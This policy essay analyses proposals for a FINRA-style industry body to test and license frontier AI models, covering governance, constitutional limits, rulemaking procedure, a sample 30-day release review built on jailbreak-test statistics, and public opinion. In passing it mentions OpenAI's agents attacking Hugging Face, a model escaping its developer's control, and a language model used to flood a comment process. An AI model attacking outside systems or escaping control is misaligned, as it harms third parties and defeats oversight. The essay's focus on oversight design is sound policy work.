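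FINRA's staff and board develop new rules, but the SEC usually has to approve them. The SEC publishes each proposal and takes comments. By statute, it must decide within 45 days of publication, or up to 240 days if it opens formal proceedings. Some minor changes, such as new fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules or add its own.

FINRA's staff inspect firms and bring disciplinary cases, most of which end in a settlement. A firm that contests a case goes before a hearing panel, and can then appeal to FINRA's internal appeals council, then the SEC and then a federal court. In November FINRA fined a brokerage $4.2 million for approving more than 120,000 accounts without properly checking who the customers were. More than 50 customers had sent a photograph of a landscape instead of an identity document, according to A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage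 Firm $4.2 Million For Anti-Money Laundering* (2026). The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. Its checks had fallen behind during fast growth that ended in September 2023, three years before the fine.

Three years is a long time to wait if the failure is a dangerous model. FINRA can work this way because it mostly polices how brokers behave and does little to vet investments before firms sell them. An AI body would have to examine the product first. Supporters of a "FINRA for AI" are therefore borrowing FINRA's legal structure and can't assume that its inspection methods will carry over.

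### One AI rule from draft to sanction

The most detailed plan comes from Mark Thomas, who has worked at technology start-ups and in the White House budget office. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes turning the part of CAISI that tests models into a supervising regulator within the Commerce Department, with a new industry body beneath it. Following one example rule shows how they would share the work. The rule bars a developer from releasing a model capable of writing working cyberattacks until its safeguards have withstood a fixed set of jailbreak attempts.

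The supervisor asks the industry body for a rule and sets a deadline. The body's technical staff write a draft with help from engineers on loan from the developers. Safety officers from each developer sit on a standing committee that can take concerns directly to the board. After the board votes, the draft goes to the supervisor and becomes binding only if the supervisor approves it. If the body misses the deadline or proposes a rule that is too weak, the supervisor can write the rule itself. Thomas thinks this threat is necessary because the body would otherwise write only the minimum that the statute requires.

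If a developer's model fails the test, examiners who work separately from the test's designers ask for stronger safeguards. Thomas expects most disputes to end there, with a repair and no punishment. A developer that insists the test is wrong can have a formal hearing, then appeal to the board, the supervisor and a federal court in turn. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring. The supervisor would handle heavier sanctions, such as a large fine or the suspension of a model already on the market.

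Thomas would also apply the tests to models that a developer uses only internally. That would have given an outsider a reason to examine OpenAI's agents before they attacked Hugging Face, whereas a rule limited to public releases would not have.

### How the 2026 plans differ

Thomas first proposed a supervised body in April 2026. Google adopted the structure in a June white paper and called its version a FARO. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a Frontier AI Standards Body in an essay and said he hoped it would be running by the end of the year. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised his plan. On 17 July Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the administration.

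| | Thomas | Hassabis | Treasury plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | A regulator built from CAISI, in the Commerce Department | The federal government | The SEC in July; a Treasury official by September, according to Gadinis |
| Board | Independent governors outnumber industry by two or three | Independent technical experts | Undisclosed, though AI companies and Wall Street would both help set standards |
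| Members | Developers with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers | Undisclosed |
| Testing period | No fixed length, but a model must pass before use | Up to 30 days before release | Before release, length undisclosed |
| Funding | A levy on companies that supply computing power | The AI industry | Undecided in July |
| Compulsory? | Yes, by statute | Voluntary at first, then a condition of release in the United States | Reports differ |

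Google's white paper would also apply the rules to foreign developers' models, and eventually have each country test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. Until then, Thomas would stop American cloud companies from offering foreign models that had not met the American rules. He would also have the supervisor keep a register of cleared versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He concedes that a determined individual could get around these controls. A bank or hospital couldn't do so easily, and business customers account for most of the use.

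The plans disagree most about who should sit on the board. Hassabis wants leading technical experts, even winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Thomas thinks the staff can supply the expertise and that governors need judgement and a willingness to confront companies. A Turing Award winner may have those qualities too, but many of the most eminent researchers have worked for frontier developers or hold shares in them, so Hassabis's plan would have few independent candidates.

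Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but his method of choosing them would give the industry a veto over the people meant to watch it. A candidate would need separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. On a board with 10 industry governors and 12 independents, five industry governors could block every candidate. If they did so until two independent seats fell empty, the two sides would have equal numbers. Letting the existing independents fill a seat alone after 60 days would limit the damage.

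### What became of the Treasury plan

By mid-July the plan had reached White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, but Trump had not yet seen it. In mid-August officials presented it to him and to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. That week or soon after, Trump called Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who said he opposed the plan, according to a senior official quoted in Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*, which relays a Politico story. Another person briefed on the call said Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to change course but urged him to appoint people who shared his light-touch approach.

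In an essay that month, Zuckerberg wrote that slowing a model's release "even by a month" would put America's lead over China at risk. Hassabis's review could take a month, though it would delay the release by less than that if the developer used the time to prepare its launch. Zuckerberg had also warned in July that a few leading companies could shape regulation in their favour and shut out newcomers, according to Asia Today's *저커버그 “중국 AI 모델 차단, 효과적 해결책 아냐”*. That worry is reasonable for any body its members help to run. But if the second account of the call is right, he was also trying to influence who would sit on this one.

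There was a competing proposal inside the White House. 张 reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, compared a government regulator to a vehicle licensing office where models would queue for inspection. He preferred voluntary labels, like the film industry's age ratings for its own films. Film ratings work because they help the person choosing the film. A label on an AI model would not help a hospital whose computers are attacked with that model, because the hospital did not choose it.

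By December the Treasury plan had stalled. Trump signed the voluntary accord with the companies on 29 September. The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* reports that in an interview published on 3 October, Bessent called warnings of existential risk alarmist and said that people at the labs "have to accept responsibility". elbalad.news' *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي : التحذيرات من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي "مبالغ فيها وغير مفيدة"* reports that Trump rejected new federal rules that week and argued that the Justice Department and the FBI could enforce existing law. The Justice Department's AI task force, announced in November, is to advise on proposals that encourage innovation "without burdensome regulation" (The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

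The administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn the plan, and the Super Intelligence Force could revive it in its report. But the official most closely associated with the plan was by then recommending something much closer to self-regulation.

### Pay, speed and a board beyond the president's reach

A private body can pay its experts what they could earn elsewhere. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer, about five times the top of the normal federal pay scale. Fifty such engineers would cost $50 million a year, five times CAISI's present budget. The money would be easy to raise, because a 0.05 percent levy on spending on computing power would bring in $50 million for every $100 billion spent.

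Congress could in theory let an agency pay as much as a private body. It already lets the SEC and some other financial regulators pay more than most of the civil service, though far less than $1 million. Thomas accepts that a government body could have every advantage of a private one, but argues from experience that Congress never grants them all together. He is probably right about pay, since few members of Congress would want to defend paying a civil servant several times their own salary.

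The industry body can skip the usual federal procedure when it drafts a rule, but this saves less time than it seems to because the supervisor still has to approve the result. If drafting took 30 days and the supervisor kept to the SEC's basic limit of 45 days, the rule would be ready in about 11 weeks. If the supervisor used the full 240 days, it would take nine months. In one recent case, FINRA filed a rule on 22 January and the SEC was still dealing with it on 23 April (SEC, 2026).

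Congress could save time by having the supervisor approve only the general requirement, such as how often safeguards may fail. The industry body could then replace the list of jailbreak attempts used to test them whenever attackers found new ones. The new list would take effect at once, as some of FINRA's minor rule changes do, and the supervisor could suspend it later.

Thomas considers the board the best protection against political control. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them, so a president who disliked a test result could not fire them.

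This protection depends on the body being truly private. In 2002 Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors and said in the statute that it was not part of the government. But the SEC chose the board's members, and in a 2010 Supreme Court case, all parties accepted that it was governmental for constitutional purposes. The Court struck down one of the two layers of restrictions on the president's power to remove its members. It distinguished the board from private self-regulatory organizations because the government had created it and appointed its members.

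Congress would create the AI body too, and Thomas suggests the statute might name its first independent governors, since no board would yet exist to choose them. A court might accept that as a one-time step. In a 1995 case about Amtrak, the passenger railway, the Supreme Court treated a corporation as part of the government partly because the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Giving the supervisor more say over later appointments would weaken the claim that the president can't remove the people appointed.

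### The limit on private power

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give a private group the power to bind other people without government supervision. The Supreme Court applied this limit in 1936 to a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Congress rewrote the law so that industry boards proposed prices and a federal commission approved or changed them, and the Court upheld it in 1940. The supervisor in FINRA-style designs has the same job as that commission.

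Horse racing has tested the doctrine most severely in recent years. In 2020 Congress authorized a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write national rules on doping and safety, subject to FTC approval. A federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled the arrangement unconstitutional in 2022 because the FTC could not change the rules. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC that power. In 2024 the same court upheld the amended rulemaking process but struck down the authority's enforcement powers, because the FTC had too little control over how it investigated and punished people. Two other appeals courts upheld the amended law.

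In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider the horse-racing cases. It had just upheld the role of a private company that helps run a telephone subsidy programme, largely because the company advises the Federal Communications Commission, which makes the decisions. The ruling strengthens the legal case for an AI body that makes recommendations, but gives much less support to one that can stop a release by itself.

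FINRA has run into the same limit. It tried to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities through an expedited process, with the expulsion taking effect before the SEC reviewed the merits. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington found at a preliminary stage that this was probably unlawful. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) points out that expulsion from FINRA effectively puts a brokerage out of business. A developer that needs a pass from an industry body to release a model is in a similar position each time it is denied one.

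An AI body would therefore need a supervisor that can quickly rewrite its rules and reverse its decisions. But Frazier, who writes for the Cato Institute, argues that each of these powers makes the body less independent and brings back the approvals and delays it was supposed to avoid. Too much supervision makes the body effectively part of the agency above it, though too little may be unconstitutional.

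He finds that the second thing happened in finance. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said that government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". After self-regulation repeatedly fell short, Congress in 1975 gave the SEC more power to approve, change and add to the private bodies' rules. The drift continued on 20 November 2026, when the SEC proposed to take over a huge database of stock market orders and trades that FINRA and the exchanges run together. The SEC concluded that shared control among 29 private bodies had made the database hard to manage. The National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* puts its running costs at nearly $250 million a year before recent savings.

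A president who controls the supervisor also has much of the power he would have through an ordinary agency. The supervisor can reverse the result on appeal if the industry body fails a favoured company's model, and it can enforce the rules directly against a disfavoured company whose model the body passes. Trump's view of the SEC gives little reason to think he would leave a supervisor alone. In late November he announced that the SEC's chairman would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory, though the SEC gave no details (The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026)).

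The private board is still useful because the president would have to overrule it publicly. His appointees could not stop its examiners from producing a test result, and if the statute required publication, anyone could compare that result with the supervisor's decision. This benefit is smaller than that of independence, but it doesn't depend on how the courts rule on removal.

Gadinis would shrink the supervisor's role instead. He bases his proposal on accounting, where in 2001 an international standards board separated from the profession that funded it. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto the choice of who oversees the board, but it has no other power over the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. This arrangement keeps politicians out of the drafting, but the board doesn't license or punish anyone. Public authorities decide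 whether to adopt a standard and then enforce it, so an official would still make the hardest decision about a frontier model.

Frazier proposes splitting the body by type of risk. Private evaluators for cyber risks would answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and those for biological risks to the health department, with CAISI setting a common minimum standard. Private bodies would handle research, testing and audits, while the government would keep the power to impose fines and bans. Keeping those powers with the government is sensible and would remove much of the legal risk. Splitting up the testing is less convincing, because the same few experts would have to staff several bodies, one model would need several reviews, and no existing agency is responsible for a model that escapes its developer's control.

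### FINRA's record

The worst failure came under FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed its dealers. Dealers then quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks and reported that dealers in 70 of them almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense.

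Outsiders, rather than the association itself, noticed the problem. In 1996 the SEC found that the association had enforced its rules inadequately and that dealers had too much influence over it. The settlement imposed 14 obligations, including substantial public representation in the association's governance, which is the origin of FINRA's public majority.

On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it end the public majority on its board. Under the proposal, the board would have 13 to 20 members, and industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). A 13-member board would have seven industry governors, five public ones and the chief executive, so the industry could win any vote alone. On a 20-member board, the industry would have ten votes and need one more for a majority.

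FINRA argues that the old conflict ended when it separated from Nasdaq in 2006, that professional staff control enforcement, and that industry governors understand the business better. These arguments are fair for brokers but would be much weaker for an AI body, whose members would compete over the models it approved. The proposal also shows the risk of relying on a public majority to prevent capture. If Congress leaves the make-up of the board to by-laws, the body can ask to change it once the last scandal is forgotten, and an official whom the president can dismiss will decide.

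The evidence on FINRA's everyday work is mixed. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and past offenders were five times as likely to offend again as the average adviser. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who did found new ones in the industry within a year. The study was possible because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary histories, which is more than most industries do, but many repeat offenders kept working with customers even though their records were public.

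FINRA has also missed large frauds. In 2009, a committee it had appointed found that at least five sources had warned FINRA between 2003 and 2005 about the investments sold by Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost customers billions of dollars. The SEC also had early warnings about Stanford and was no quicker to stop him. We cannot test how a government agency would have performed in FINRA's place, so these failures do not show that a public regulator would have done better.

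Investors' lawyers think FINRA still favours its members. FINRA runs the arbitration system in which most customers must bring complaints against their brokers. In May 2026 the lawyers' association PIABA (2026) objected that new proposals would make it easier to dismiss cases before a hearing and would shrink the pool of arbitrators.

### What would make it more than self-regulation

Developers could easily call a body a "FINRA for AI" while leaving out the parts that give FINRA its force, starting with the law that compels firms to join. Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews and make them compulsory once they were shown to work, which is a reasonable way to test new methods. But if the companies or a president friendly to them decide when the methods work well enough, the reviews may never become compulsory. The statute should set the date when they do, and officials who want to postpone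 it should have to ask Congress.

The body would also need a right to examine models. At present each developer grants access one release at a time, under a confidentiality agreement. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, consider guaranteed access essential because examiners can otherwise judge only what a company chooses to show them. They add that, unlike FINRA, a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be national security secrets. It would need nearly as much protection as an intelligence agency, without becoming part of one.

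Their main condition is that Congress separate three jobs from the start, in both structure and funding: writing safety standards without industry money, building shared testing equipment (perhaps through an existing engineering organization such as MLCommons), and evaluating models.

Thomas's design doesn't meet this condition, because one organization would both write the standards and examine the models. His levy on computing power would make the organization less dependent on any single developer, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon both sell computing power and develop AI models, so some of the money would still come from companies under review. Congress could pay for the small group that writes the standards, and the levy could pay for the expensive testing.

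No design for an AI industry body can match FINRA's size. FINRA can expel one of its 3,000 firms with little effect, but Thomas's threshold would give an AI body only a handful of members. Each would know how the others had voted, and expelling one would remove a large part of the industry. His board would have to begin with a seat for each founding developer, because an election among five or six companies for ten seats makes no sense. So few companies can easily agree to be lenient with one another, even though each has a reason to want its rivals examined closely. The supervisor should therefore have its own testing team and re-examine some of the models the body has passed, without telling anyone in advance which ones.

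## Setting the procedure for release decisions and public participation

Whichever body Congress chooses will have to write a general standard for releasing models and then apply it to each model. The public can participate fully in writing the standard, because how often a safeguard may fail and who should get early access to a powerful model are partly questions of values, and debating them doesn't delay a product's release. Public participation is harder during the review of a single model, because each day of review costs the developer money, the file contains trade secrets, and some of the findings would help an attacker.

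The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in two cases about Denver property owners. In 1908 it required a hearing for owners whom the city was charging individually for paving a street. In 1915 it refused hearings to owners after the state raised every property valuation in the city by 40 percent. A general rule affects too many people to give each one a hearing, so they have to protect themselves through politics.

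### Writing the standard

Suppose an agency wants a rule for models that can write working cyberattacks. Under the rule, a developer could release such a model only if fewer than 1 percent of jailbreak attempts got past its safeguards. In ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency would take six steps.

1. It drafts the rule and, if the rule is significant, sends it to the White House budget office, which normally has up to 90 days to review it.
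2. It publishes the proposal and the legal authority for it. Courts also expect it to release the studies it relied on, so outsiders could see why it chose 1 percent.
3. Anyone can comment, usually for 30 to 60 days. A hospital might want a stricter limit, and a start-up might want a cheaper test.
4. The agency reads the comments and revises the draft. It could lower the limit to 0.5 percent, but if it added a rule on biological weapons, it would have to publish a new proposal.
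5. After another White House review, it publishes the final rule with its reasons and its answers to the significant comments.
6. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days for a major rule. Congress can vote to overturn it, though the president can veto that vote.

A major rule takes effect after about 16 months if drafting takes three months, each White House review takes 90 days, comments stay open for 60 days and the agency spends three months answering them. Some rules take much longer. The Institute for Security and Technology's markup of OpenAI's blueprint gives the example of a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

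These steps make favouritism harder because the agency has to set the limit before it knows whose models will pass. Officials could still choose a test that suits one company, but its rivals would object on the public record and the agency would have to answer them.

The APA exempts military and foreign affairs functions from notice and comment, and officials could argue that much of frontier AI regulation falls under that exemption. Congress should therefore require in the statute that release standards go through the full notice-and-comment procedure. The agency can keep the individual test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its safeguards to pass the test.

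### What judges check

A developer that objects to a rule or a decision can ask a federal court to set it aside as "arbitrary and capricious". Judges ask whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence, considered the obvious alternatives and reached a conclusion that follows from its reasons, not whether they would have made the same choice. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, because it had come to doubt that the belts would help. The Supreme Court rejected the decision in 1983, partly because officials had not considered requiring airbags alone.

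The test also restrains favouritism, as a 1965 case about a Florida radio station shows. The station's owners had produced rigged television quiz shows for NBC. The FCC refused to renew the station's licence but renewed NBC's. An appeals court sent the case back because the FCC had not explained the difference. The judges added that the FCC could not simply list factual differences but had to explain why they mattered under the statute. An AI agency that treated two similar models differently would have to give the same kind of explanation.

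An agency can depart from its earlier decisions, but it must admit the change and give good reasons. It must explain more fully if it contradicts its earlier findings or if companies have relied on the old policy. This duty has limits, as e-cigarette makers found when they complained that the FDA had changed the evidence it wanted after they applied to sell flavoured products. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously found that the agency's decisions were consistent enough with its earlier guidance. AI developers should therefore want the evidence requirements in a binding rule, because vague guidance leaves officials room to change their demands.

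Judges also now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). An agency therefore cannot easily interpret a term such as "severe risk" broadly for a critic's model and narrowly for a friend's.

The drawback is that judges may have to settle technical terms that Congress left vague. The markup of OpenAI's blueprint found that duties on testing, whistleblowers and liability depend on "severe risk", a term the company never defined. Congress could avoid years of litigation by defining the main risks and expressly letting the agency decide how to measure them. *Loper Bright* allows this, and courts would then check only whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned well.

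### A 30-day review, day by day

The illustrative timetable below assumes that the agency already has a published standard and enough staff. The model in the example can write working cyberattacks, so it has to meet the 1 percent limit.

| Day | What happens | How it protects against unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The developer submits the model, its own test results and its launch plan. | The agency starts the clock once the file is complete, under the same checklist for everyone. |
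| 3–12 | Staff attack the safeguards 6,300 times, and 80 attacks succeed. They run the same attacks on the closest rival model. | The agency can see whether the problem is special to this developer. |
| 13 | The agency sends a preliminary finding that the model fails, with the evidence. | The developer knows what it has to answer. |
| 14–18 | The developer replies and strengthens the safeguards. | Its reply goes into the record. |
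| 19–24 | Staff retest with 6,300 new attacks, and 30 succeed. An outside reviewer checks the method. | Someone without a stake in the first result looks at it. |
| 25–28 | The heads of the agency approve the release and sign written reasons. | They must explain any departure from earlier decisions. |
| 29–30 | The agency publishes a summary with the limit, the result, the reasons and a log of outside contacts. | The public can see who tried to influence the decision. |
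| 31–40 | The developer or a public advocate can appeal to officials who took no part. | A mistake can be corrected before anyone goes to court. |

The number of attacks matters because many results depend on luck when there are few attacks. The next table compares the chance of passing for weak safeguards, which fail 1 percent of the time, and good ones, which fail 0.5 percent of the time.

| Size of test | Successful attacks allowed | Weak safeguards pass | Good safeguards pass |
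|---|---|---|---|
| 630 attacks | 2 | 5% | 39% |
| 6,300 attacks | 49 | 4% | Over 99% |

Both tests nearly always catch weak safeguards, but the smaller one also rejects most of the good ones. A better-funded agency could run the larger test, and would therefore treat careful developers more fairly without becoming more lenient. Retests give weak safeguards more chances to pass. A 4 percent chance of passing on one attempt becomes about 8 percent over two, so the timetable allows only one retest.

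These figures are reliable only if the attacks are independent and resemble what criminals would try. Real attackers share the methods that work, so human experts should also look for a single jailbreak that succeeds every time. The agency could record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights to check that the developer sells the version it submitted, but this would not reveal whether the developer had added tools or weakened safeguards.

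Even when a review is quick, a lawsuit over the decision can be slow. A developer's model may be obsolete by the time it wins in court eight months later, so the ten-day internal appeal matters more in practice. People who think a decision was too lenient have a harder time challenging it, because a federal court will hear them only if the decision harms them in a concrete way. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that doctors who objected to the FDA's easing of access to an abortion drug could not sue over it. A rival developer could probably sue over a lenient approval, but it would be doing so to protect its own sales.

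The contact log would help against private pressure, including from the president. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled that the APA's ban on private contacts during formal hearings covered the president and his staff. The ban does not apply to most informal decisions, so Congress would have to extend it to cover release reviews. A president might argue that the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on his power over agencies lets him give instructions anyway. A rule requiring officials to publish these contacts would be easier to defend than a ban.

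### Emergency orders that expire

Sometimes an agency can't wait 30 days. Suppose a month after release, a researcher finds a jailbreak that lets anyone use the model to attack hospitals. The agency should be able to order the developer to block that use immediately, or to withdraw the model if blocking doesn't work.

The safeguards should start immediately too. In June, Anthropic waited 18 days with no hearing. Under this procedure, the agency would send written reasons within 24 hours. By day seven, a judge who had no part in the order would hold a hearing, in private if the evidence is secret. The order would end on day ten unless the judge confirmed it. A confirmed order could last another 30 days, during which the agency would complete an ordinary review.

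Aviation law already sets short deadlines for reviewing emergency decisions. If the FAA suspends a pilot's or an airline's certificate in an emergency, the holder has two days to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether the emergency is real. The board then has five days to decide.

Congress should also stop officials from renewing an order endlessly. The SEC once had the power to suspend trading in a stock for ten days without a hearing, and it halted trading in one company's shares for more than a year by issuing consecutive orders. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that the commission could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. An AI statute should likewise require new evidence to renew an order.

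Sunstein says courts should "probably" be able to review his proposed commission's emergency orders. His hesitation is understandable, since a judge who misreads technical evidence might allow the release of a dangerous model. But without outside review, the agency would decide for itself whether it had faced an emergency. A dangerous model could also be released if an order expires before a delayed hearing ends, so the judge should be able to extend the order once for a few days.

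Brookings argues that Congress must also make export-control orders meet the standards of the new AI law, because the executive would otherwise use them to bypass the new system when it suited. Congress could let the Commerce Department act first in a real emergency but require it to give reasons and hold a hearing by the same deadlines.

### Whose comments change the rules

Supporters of public participation claim that it improves decisions and makes people more willing to accept them. But much of the research on rulemaking suggests that the public takes little part and that companies benefit most.

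In *A Bias towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Businesses wrote more than half of the comments. The researchers compared each proposal with the final rule to see whether the agency had moved towards more regulation or less. Agencies tended to move in the direction businesses wanted and did not appear to respond the same way to other groups. However, most of the rules attracted little public attention, and a rule on frontier AI would attract much more.

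Companies can also influence a rule before the public sees it. *Rulemaking in the Shade*, by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Before each proposal appeared, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with the agency, while public interest groups averaged fewer than one.

Court review may increase regulated firms' advantage. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* explains that an agency must answer detailed comments for its rules to survive in court, and that regulated firms write most of those comments. An agency with limited staff therefore spends much of its time answering the companies most able to sue it. Ending court review would remove the main check on favouritism, so it seems better to help other groups write comments that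 an agency has to answer.

Lobbying continues during White House review. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules and found that rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied. They found no such effect when only public interest groups did.

The companies in these studies may have been right. A company may know that a proposed test would break its software, and an agency should listen to it. Other groups sometimes influence rules too. Research by Maraam Dwidar, described in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies change rules in response to interest groups, especially coalitions of different kinds of organizations. A hospital association, a bank and a consumer group that agree on a safety limit may therefore have more influence together than separately.

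### Eighteen million fake comments

The number of comments is a poor measure of public opinion. In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Arbel (2021) reported that the agency received more than 22 million comments, and that the New York Attorney General later found nearly 18 million of them were fake.

The broadband industry paid for about 8.5 million of the fake comments the FCC received on net neutrality, through a $4.2 million campaign, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Marketing firms were supposed to find real supporters of repeal but mostly invented people's consent. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that about 9.3 million fake comments supported the rules under made-up identities, and that one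 college student in California submitted about 7.7 million of them. The Attorney General did not find that the broadband companies had broken New York law but said their conduct raised serious concerns, according to Law&Crime.

The fake comments probably did not decide the outcome, since the FCC's majority already wanted repeal and agencies do not have to side with the majority of comments. A few detailed comments mattered more, including warnings from Santa Clara County in California and others that internet providers might slow down emergency services. In 2019 an appeals court upheld most of the repeal but sent part of it back because the FCC had failed to address this danger. Participation improved the decision in this case because commenters supplied a fact or an argument that the agency had missed.

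AI makes it easier to write convincing fake comments. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho health-care proposal. They were more than half of the comments submitted, and people he tested could not reliably tell them from real ones. Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, warned in 2021 that officials had noticed the fraudulent comments on net neutrality only because they were crude. An AI agency could verify commenters' identities, but some employees of frontier developers would then be afraid to comment. The agency would do better to accept anonymous evidence, judge each comment by its content, and measure public opinion another way.

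### Whom Americans trust to oversee AI

Surveys are a better measure, but their results depend heavily on the choices they offer. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a poll in which likely voters chose between two approaches after reading arguments for each. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) covers disputes between the government and companies. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll in which people could pick three institutions. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) describes a Fox News poll that covered each institution's responsibility separately.

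| Poll and sample | Question, closely paraphrased | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June | Should companies set and check their own safety standards, or should the federal government? | Government 62%, companies 24%, not sure 14% |
| AIPI, same voters | Should government review before release be voluntary or required? | Required 65%, voluntary 22%, not sure 14% |
| Verasight, 1,690 adults, 18–19 June | Who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
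| Balara, 1,002 registered voters, 15–18 May | How much responsibility should each have? (Share answering "a great deal") | Tech industry 54%, federal government 51%, states 39% |
| Navigator Research, Americans surveyed in October | Which three do you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, new federal agency like the FDA 33%, AI companies 21%, none of those listed 17% |

Most Americans seem to want compulsory review, and more would give the final say to the government than to the companies. They are much less sure about the people who would run the reviews. In a September AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and 31 percent approved of President Trump's handling of it (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

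"Independent experts" did well in the Navigator poll partly because the phrase doesn't describe an actual institution, so people could imagine experts they liked without asking who would appoint or pay them. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 percent of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The word "bipartisan" may have raised support in the same way. Congress can no longer guarantee that an agency will stay bipartisan, because the president can probably dismiss the other party's members.

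Many people also have no firm opinion. Less than a week after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and 56 percent said they didn't know enough about the situation. In a RAND survey of 2,000 adults from spring 2025, the most common answer to who should manage advanced AI was "none of the above". Most of those who chose an institution preferred a partnership, either between countries or between government and business (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*).

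These answers are consistent with a system in which outside experts test models and accountable officials make the release decision. They show clearer support for publishing test results, with 89 percent of respondents in the Verasight poll in favor of making companies disclose safety-test results for their most powerful systems.

### Giving outsiders a real part

A public advocate's office, small but with its own budget, could correct some of the imbalance in rulemaking by writing technical comments on behalf of people who can't afford to hire experts. During a release review, the advocate could read the confidential file and appeal a lenient decision. For the $4.2 million that the broadband campaign spent, Congress could employ 16 specialists for a year at $250,000 each.

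Many states have similar offices that argue for households when electricity companies ask to raise prices. In a 2014 study, Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that regulators in states with such advocates tended to allow utilities lower profits. Congress would have to require and fund the office from the start. In 1978 it authorized an office to help the public take part in federal energy decisions, but the energy commission did not open that office until 2021.

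Expert advisory committees are easier to set up. Federal law already requires them to have balanced membership and mostly open meetings. Their weakness is members' ties to industry. In a 2006 article, Peter Lurie and colleagues reported that at least one member disclosed a conflict of interest at 73 percent of the 221 FDA drug advisory meetings they studied. Excluding those members' votes would often have made the margin less favourable to the drug but would not have changed the majority's view. An AI committee should still bar members with shares in a developer from voting on its model, but let them answer questions if nobody else knows the subject as well.

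Citizens' panels are better suited to questions about values. An agency could choose 100 people at random, pay them to hear both sides over several weekends, and ask them to recommend how much delay to accept for a lower risk. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) gives American examples such as the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and Utah's Common Ground Panels. Rose would have the public set priorities and leave technical implementation to experts.

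Discussion in panels can change people's views. In the late 1990s, Texas electricity companies brought together random samples of customers to discuss future power supplies. After the discussions, the share willing to pay at least a little more each month for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent on average. Texas soon adopted a renewable energy requirement, though the panels were only one influence on it.

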